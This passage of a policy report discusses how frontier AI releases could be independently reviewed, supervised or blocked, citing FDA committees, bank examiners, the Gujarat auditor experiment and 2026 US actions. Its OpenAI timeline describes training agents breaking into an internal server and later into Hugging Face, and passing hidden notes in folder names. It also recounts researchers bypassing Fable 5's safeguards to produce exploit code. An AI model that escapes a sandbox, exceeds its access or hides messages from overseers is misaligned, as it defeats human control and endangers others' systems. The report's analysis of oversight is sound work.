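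Nguyen and colleagues doubt that rules about seats can solve the problem, which is one reason they would separate the functions. They also want to make testing AI models a career, with secure posts and conflict-of-interest rules, so that testers do not treat it as a step towards a job at an AI company. The planned private body shows how few experts are independent. Paul Christiano, a reported candidate for its scientific adviser, advises the government's AI testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not formally approached everyone on the list of candidates, and he may never take the post.

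### Secret evidence

Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA inspection has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. A test of Heron 2, however, might produce a working attack on the power grid. The organisation would hold such findings about every leading company's models, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. The earlier example assumed that each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking. If that were true of each member of a 22-person board, independently, the chance of a leak would be about 10%, not counting staff.

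Google replies that employees could hold security clearances and that final audit reports would go to the FARO confidentially. These measures would protect the evidence, but they would also protect the FARO from criticism, because outsiders could not tell whether it had been too lenient. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels fixed before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without a set limit.

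Public ratings would let outsiders notice if a company's models always passed and later caused trouble, but outsiders could not check a particular decision beforehand. A few board members with clearances could do that by reading everything and telling the other members whether the rating matched the evidence, though the others would have to trust them.

### Who gains from the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the laboratories' safety campaign as a strategy to shut out competitors.

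Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to train, so the cost of obeying safety rules adds little to the barrier to entry. Hassabis would exempt smaller models. Both replies address cost but not the content of the rules. If the board required every developer to be able to withdraw a model within an hour, Google and OpenAI could comply cheaply, while developers of open weights would have no way to comply. Such a rule might be justified for Heron 2, but it would also remove a competitor, and the companies voting for it would profit whatever their motives.

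Gomez's complaint has some basis, because under Thomas's design foreign companies would have to follow the rules without voting on them, and companies that deploy open-weight models would answer to the government supervisor without joining the organisation. Thomas's best safeguards are that the supervisor, not the industry, would decide which developers must join, and that outsiders could comment on rules before they took effect. The seats Hassabis proposes for open-source representatives would also help, if there were enough of them to affect a vote.

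### The FDA's advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug, but in difficult cases it first asks an advisory committee, whose advice it can reject. A typical drug committee has about ten to fifteen voting members, mostly doctors and scientists, who serve terms of up to four years. The FDA can add specialists for a particular meeting. An industry representative may speak but not vote. The members receive the company's evidence and the FDA staff's analysis, usually discuss them in public for a day, and then vote.

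The FDA usually follows the votes of its advisory committees. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency's decisions matched 88% of votes between 2010 and 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but also about a third of those they opposed. An earlier study of medical products from 2008 to 2015, by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), found that the FDA disagreed with the committee in 22% of cases and was stricter in three-quarters of these. The two studies covered different products and years. They may also have treated delays differently, since a company whose drug the FDA refuses can win approval later with better data.

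A high rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees does not prove that the committees changed its decisions, because both read much of the same evidence. Their influence is easier to judge when they disagree, as they did over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the main question before a committee was whether one favourable trial was enough evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on a different legal ground, and three committee members resigned. Because the vote was public, anyone could see that the agency had overruled its advisers, and Congress investigated.

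An AI board with the same advisory status would have less power than Hassabis's standards body, which could eventually keep a model off the market. Developers would also gain less from capturing it, because they would still have to convince the agency. But the FDA can rely on advice because it has its own reviewers and the legal power to refuse approval. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, would need a new law to become that kind of regulator, and its director resigned in July after about three months. The FDA also chooses which products go to a committee. Committees met 50 times on drugs in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, so an AI board that depended on an agency's invitation might never review the models for which its advice was most needed.

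## Rotating reviewers and resident supervisors

An expert board mostly judges evidence that other people have gathered. Those people have to go into the company, run tests, read internal records and question the engineers. They can review one model and then hand over to others, or stay for years, as examiners do at large American banks.

### What a reviewer gains and loses by staying

A new reviewer does not know which test results are normal, which engineer to ask or where the company keeps records of failed runs. She learns all this by reviewing two or three models. But the company can capture her in that time without offering a bribe, because she spends many hours with the engineers, may come to share their view of which risks matter, and may start thinking about working there.

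Suppose each model a reviewer examines makes her more likely to find a serious flaw but less likely to report one against the company's wishes. The percentages in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

| Model she examines | Finds the flaw | Reports it if she finds it | Finds and reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Second | 60% | 90% | 54% |
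| Third | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Fourth | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Fifth | 78% | 50% | 39% |

If a new reviewer took over for every model, the public would learn of 38% of serious flaws. The average would be 49% if reviewers changed after every third model and 47% if they changed after every fifth. Overlap between reviewers helps more than fine-tuning the length of their terms. If each newcomer first worked beside her predecessor for one model, she would start at 60% without having grown close to the company, and the average over three models would rise to 60%. The overlap costs a second salary, and the predecessor may pass on her sympathy for the company as well as her knowledge.

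A reviewing organisation can also stay in place while its individual reviewers rotate. Since 2002, American law has required the partner who leads the audit of a listed company to step aside after five years, but it lets the accounting firm continue indefinitely. The new partner inherits the files and most of the team. But changing the partner doesn't remove the firm's incentive to keep its client.

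### Who assigns, pays and dismisses

Short terms do little to make a reviewer independent if the company picks and pays her. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 pays $2 million for each review and releases three models a year. A reviewer who approves all three can hope for another $6 million next year, while one who objects may get nothing. Sending her to a different company each year would not remove her incentive to approve if the companies talk to one another about reviewers.

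A regulator could instead draw reviewers by lot from a list, pay them from a fund that every developer pays into, and keep the power to dismiss them. Random assignment stops a company from choosing a lenient reviewer. But it could also assign a biologist to test a hacking model, so the regulator would have to draw from people qualified for the particular test. There may be only a handful of such people in frontier AI.

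### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in India tested most of these changes together. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat had to commission private audits of their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to try another system. They picked 233 of 473 sampled plants at random. For two years these plants got randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a common pool. Technicians later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants, also chosen at random. In the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

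Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the dirtiest cutting most. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the old arrangement, rather than dishonest character, led Gujarat's auditors to misreport.

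This experiment is the best available evidence against letting AI companies choose and pay their own reviewers. The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. They also did not test how long an auditor should stay with one plant.

The auditors were also measuring something easier to check. A technician can put a second instrument in the same chimney, and a second team could usefully repeat a random sample of Heron 2's hacking tests. But no instrument can accurately measure whether a model will deceive its users next year. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the test. Even an honest,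 well-paid AI auditor could therefore be wrong about how a model will behave.

### Federal and state examiners at the same banks

Banks chartered by American states have two supervisors, one federal and one state. For many of these banks, the two take turns, usually every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule the bank cannot influence. Both use the same rating scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two supervisors' judgments of the same bank.

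Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners raised ratings more often, partly undoing the change when their turn came. Banks reported worse loans and held more capital relative to their assets when the federal examiners were in charge. Where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government assistance. The researchers attributed the gap partly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and partly to differences in resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

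The finding suggests that two teams can apply the same written standard to the same AI model and reach different verdicts. It also shows that rotation has a benefit unrelated to capture, because the examiners could not have been compared without it. But the study compared agencies rather than individuals, and both agencies kept returning, so it provides no evidence that examiners become more lenient the longer they stay.

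Unlike these banks, an AI company chooses when to submit a model for review. If it knew a strict team would take over in June, it would try to submit Heron 2 in May. The regulator should therefore draw the team after the company submits the model.

### From May to July 2026 at OpenAI

How long a reviewer needs to stay depends partly on how long it takes to understand what an AI system is doing. The break-in at Hugging Face is one well-documented case. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

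- **8 May.** During training, an AI agent gets a task that it cannot complete without the internet. It tries to break into an internal server that supplies software packages. Within a week, agents are leaving notes for one another on that server.
- **About 26 May.** Agents reach the internet through the server. An OpenAI team notices some of the notes and some of the forbidden access.
- **27 June.** A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test whose agents are using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advise that the test need not stop.
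- **4 to 7 July.** The server fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI takes it offline, makes repairs and resumes hacking tests.
- **8 July.** Agents start a new message board, this time writing their messages in the names of folders.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **19 to 21 July.** OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and tells the public.

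Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the first signs to 7 May, a day earlier. An OpenAI team saw the notes around 26 May, but 54 days passed before the company began to recognise what had happened.

A rotating reviewer in early June would have had ten days to understand what insiders failed to understand in almost eight weeks. This is an argument for reviewers who stay. The three outside researchers who investigated the incident afterwards, two from METR and one from Redwood, had an even harder task. They started with two days on site and ended with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

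But OpenAI's own staff were there the whole time and had full access. The staff who answered the alarm in June knew about the message board. In early July, according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not see it or understand what it meant. A permanent outside reviewer might have done no better unless she had the right to take the matter higher and a reason to do so.

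Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from the case that companies should record the time between a warning sign and an adequate assessment of it, though one incident cannot establish how long checking normally takes.

### From a proposed review board to a desk in the building

The idea that outsiders should examine individual releases predates these events. In May 2022, Percy Liang and three colleagues at Stanford University published *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Each developer had its own rules for sharing them, and researchers often could not get access. The paper proposed a review board to mediate between developers and researchers. A researcher would explain what access she needed and how she would handle the risks, the board would make a recommendation, and the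 developer would decide.

The board could only have advised, and its reviewers would have judged applications on paper. The main concern was also different from today's, because in 2022 people mostly complained that companies shared too little. ChatGPT came out six months later, and companies kept making their own release decisions.

On 12 September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how models behave during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman of OpenAI called employee-like access "a great idea"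 and wrote "we will do the same", in a post quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiner.

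### How far the promise had got by December

The companies and their evaluators first had to agree on who would control the results. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

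On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups of assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a great deal.

| Evaluator | Company | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people assess risks with employee-like access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
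| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people spend four months looking for models that undermine their own safeguards | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff they may speak to |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Spends six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers need OpenAI's prior approval |
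| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studies models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to what Amodei promised. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to redact certain narrow kinds of information, but METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR takes no money from AI companies. Donors and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute pay for its work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

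Another of Anthropic's evaluators, Accenture's AI business Faculty, is less clearly independent. Anthropic holds that an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it examines, but Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together. A harsh report from Faculty could damage that partnership.

OpenAI's assessors are more like rotating reviewers than resident supervisors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Under those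 terms, an evaluator in June might never have learned that the on-call staff had let the hacking test continue. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment, which seems right. But one valuable concession, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds important evidence, readers of Apollo's reports should at least learn that something is missing.

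At both companies, management chose its own evaluators. Rotating evaluators would be better, but in October the companies were considering a rule that would make rotation harder. To protect trade secrets, it would bar evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. If four organisations were qualified and four companies each needed one, all four organisations would be busy, and no company could replace an evaluator that had grown too friendly.

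### From evaluator to supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome evaluators with employee-like access but think these evaluators also need independent funding and the authority to stop the company from doing certain things. They call someone with all three a supervisor. An evaluator who finds that Heron 2 can break into hospitals can tell the company and perhaps the public, while a supervisor can also prevent the launch.

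The money would come from a pool funded by all participating laboratories and run by an independent body, much like the fund in Gujarat. The person with stop authority would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss her. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest identifying arrangements that only look independent by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays her pension.

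Before stopping anything, a supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to its board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. This resembles the enforcement ladder in banking. The lengths of these limits matter a great deal, but Rosenbacke and colleagues don't specify them. If a supervisor had raised a concern about the message board on 27 June, with limits of two, five and seven days, the last limit would have run out on 11 July, as agents were starting to break into Hugging Face's live systems. With limits of one, two and three days, the last would have run out on 3 July.

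The list of actions that the supervisor could stop would be short and public:

- starting a training run that uses more than a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, which is an isolated test environment.

A short list of decisions that the supervisor can stop protects the company from a supervisor who wants to run it, though the company could still negotiate thresholds that no model reaches. In June, the agents got out during a test that was meant to be isolated, without anyone at OpenAI deciding to let them out. A power to stop only decisions to let agents leave a sandbox might not have covered that test, so the list should also include decisions to continue a test after signs of escape.

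### A named owner for each decision

Inside the laboratory, an identifiable person, not a committee, would own each consequential decision. Before acting on a decision, the laboratory would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether it could still be undone. It would later add the outcome. The supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary that named the owner but not the people who objected, so that a junior engineer could object safely.

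The record has to cover earlier decisions as well as the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, some of which made it almost inevitable, such as classifying an incident as minor. Under their rules, the record would include the name of whoever decided to continue the hacking test on 27 June, and the reason. That person might well have made the same choice, but having to write down why agents should keep using a software server as a message board could have prompted a call to someone more senior.

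Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious. A surgeon can keep her patients' death rate low by refusing the sickest people, and a release manager could protect herself by approving nothing. A review after an accident would therefore consider whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing, as well as the outcome.

### Two clocks

The laboratory would publish how long each new generation of models took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. The team's review would have a scope fixed in advance, since otherwise it might never end.

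Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every four months, and one team checks them one at a time, taking six months for each. The team finishes checking the first model six months after it is ready, but the third takes until ten months after it is ready, by which time the laboratory has built two more. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog of unresolved findings "review debt". More teams would shorten the queue, but they could all make the same mistake if they relied on the laboratory's data.

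The clocks are only a warning sign, because a long check can be careless and a short one excellent, and checking need not take less time than building. A rule published beforehand would bind the laboratory to finish specified checks before the next step. The laboratory might, for example, promise not to start training Heron 3 until the team had examined every serious incident involving Heron 2. Laboratories would be tempted to start the building clock late or define the check narrowly, so the supervisor would keep both clocks and the original records behind them.

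### What the scheme cannot do

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask laboratories only to publish their clocks, their decision records and a list of who holds which power, which a laboratory could do next week without anyone's permission. This would be useful, but publication alone would not have stopped the agents in July. The supervisor needs a contract to have the power to stop things, and a contract binds only the companies that sign it. A laboratory that faces a stop on years of work could withdraw, reorganise or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore bring the stops into force only after a set number of laboratories had signed, so that the first to sign did not fall behind alone.

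They acknowledge other weaknesses. The supervisor would still need the laboratory's help to understand what she saw, and many of the people qualified for the job have worked for a laboratory or will. Fixed terms and a waiting period before she could work for the laboratory would reduce this conflict of interest but not eliminate it. Somebody would also have to watch the supervisor, and somebody else would have to watch that person. The power to order a shutdown is useless if the model can resist being shut down or acts faster than people can respond.

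The case for the scheme rests on theory and on older institutions, and Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it would work. Three of them also develop tools for reviewing decisions, and disclose this interest. The Gujarat experiment supports their common fund, but there a state regulator backed the auditors, and plants could not leave the scheme when they disliked a reading. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that keeping an unwilling laboratory in their scheme would require a law with licences, compulsory reporting and penalties. Amodei reached a similar view about evaluators. In November he included them among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), two months after offering them voluntarily.

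## Government power to delay or block a release

Only a government can stop an AI company that refuses to sign such a contract. No U.S. federal law requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model. In June 2026, however, federal officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general launch of another model.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had planned to sign an order on AI security in May. The draft would have let the government study new models for 90 days before release, with the companies' consent, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. He postponed it hours before the planned announcement, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

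He signed a version with a shorter period, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), puts security agencies in charge. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help the government choose "trusted partners" who also get early access.

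Under the order, government access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, who may get it well before the public. Most accounts describe the period simply as up to 30 days before release. If the government received Heron 2 on 1 March, hospital security teams might get it on 31 March and everyone else in June. The 30 days is a maximum, as in Hassabis's plan.

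The order creates no power to block a release. Section 3 bars its use as authority for a mandatory licence, and companies can decline to take part. A company that takes part and thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot appeal under the order, because section 5 gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of security partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and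 Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

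Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Reports of the shutdown's length vary. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) gives two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* gives roughly three. Rasser counts 18 days, the time the controls lasted. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) gives 19, the time the public went without Fable 5.

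The letter did not explain the security concern, and officials described their evidence to the company only orally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later tested whether eight other models, including one from a Chinese company, could produce the exploit from Amazon's report, and all eight could. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless requests more often.

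Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account needs some caution. If its tests were sound, though, the shutdown prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used any of the other eight models. The government eventually accepted a better filter, which it could have requested without cutting off hundreds of millions of people. Lutnick may not have known this on 12 June. He had received the warning within about a day, and Rasser could not establish whether any third party had checked it first.

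Lutnick set the standard, judged the evidence and chose the remedy, the combination of powers that Montesquieu warned against. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, if the item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The department has often sent such "is informed" letters to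 companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this letter's breadth as unprecedented, because it covered foreigners of every nationality.

Both powers apply only to exports. Sending a model's weights abroad would probably count as an export, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore argues that treating the model's answer as a release of its technology is a considerable stretch. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would hardly be necessary if the law already covered it.

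The department's best reply is that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. But the export rules allow a similar risk with software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

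A company in Anthropic's position has little chance of a quick appeal. Export regulations generally let it appeal to the under secretary, but he works for the secretary who signed the letter. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger must show that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorised the letter. The department lifted the controls a week later.

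### The restricted start of GPT-5.6

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without a legal order. The government had asked for a limited start, and on 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access, and that Sam Altman had told employees the government was approving customers one by one.

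OpenAI assessed the model as below the "Critical" level in hacking. It had found flaws in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after its restricted release began.

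Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, so the request would have been hard to refuse. OpenAI wrote that it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wider release, but that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Officially, the government had made no decision that OpenAI could appeal.

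### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. An official said that the framework being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Other companies that were invited to a meeting the day after the announcement learned there what the framework contained.

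Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed at that meeting. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several offices share the review, so no single one is responsible for it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

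The framework excludes open models, whose release nobody can reverse. The government may examine Heron 2 before the company sells access to it, but not an equally capable model before another company publishes its weights. The reason may be that a voluntary American scheme has no influence over Chinese developers, who make the best open models, but that doesn't justify excluding American open models.

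The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, when CBS News reported that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review. Neither the government nor a company has to disclose the result of a review, or even that one took place. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers who knew a test could train models to evade it. De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keeping the tests secret. Export rules worked this way for decades, listing the encryption key length that required a licence while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

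### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In July the House Science Committee passed the parts sent to it, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

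The rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Licensed outside organisations would also continually assess the very largest developers.

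Under the bill, the company would still decide on an ordinary release. But the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's summary. Such a risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*.

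The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in the autumn, and its sponsors were rewriting it in late November. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a new version that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what they would do about AI.

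Anthropic drafted its own bill, which Politico published in October, with a standard similar to the FRONTIER Act's. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model and leave the company to challenge the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This need not take long, because American judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two, but it would force officials to produce evidence. Anthropic says they did not do so in writing in June.

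The word "imminent" may limit the government's power under both bills more than the choice between an official and a judge does. Suppose experts estimate a 5% chance that criminals will use Heron 2 for a $50 billion attack in its first year. The expected harm is $2.5 billion, but a judge could reasonably find that an attack this unlikely is not imminent. The government might then have to wait for signs of an actual attack. That delay matters less for a hosted model than for published weights.

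### A review agency with deadlines

The think tank Third Way has called for mandatory vetting, which would let the government act before any danger was imminent. Rasser describes an agency that might do this, with its own statute, protected funding and leaders with fixed terms. It would use CAISI for technical work. The agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, have an outside party check its findings, and publish or classify them as necessary.

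For a severe and urgent threat, the agency could impose a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review, but would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and courts could review the result. Remedies would be proportionate, so a narrow way to bypass a model's safeguards might require only a fix and closer monitoring.

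If this agency had existed on 12 June and begun an emergency review when Anthropic received its letter, Fable 5 would have stayed available until at least Monday evening. By then the reviewers could have tried Amazon's technique on other models. If they had still ordered a shutdown, the agency could have kept it in place for up to 30 days before having to give its reasons, which is longer than the actual shutdown lasted. Rasser's plan therefore offers better evidence and a less drastic remedy, but not necessarily a shorter interruption.

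De Mooy asks for similar limits and adds a rule for ordinary reviews that lets the company release the model if the time runs out. To restrict it any longer, the government would have to name a legal power and give its reasons. The rule prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it makes the agency's budget very important. If companies submit five models a month and the agency can properly test only three, two are released each month without a full review. If models had to wait instead, twelve would be waiting after six months. A compromise would allow release by default for hosted models, but not for the weights of a model above the danger threshold.

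### Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act provides many of the powers that American officials had to improvise, but it does not require approval before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model poses once its training uses 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks.

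The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

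These powers can stop a model, but mostly after its release, so they suit hosted models better than open ones. The Commission also has no power over a model used only for research before it goes on the market, so it would not automatically review a dangerous internal model.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek fines, including when a developer breaks its own framework, but no state official approves or blocks a model. A company with a weak framework can therefore legally release a dangerous model, as long as it describes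 its precautions truthfully.

| Scheme | Who decides | Standard | Deadline | Appeal |
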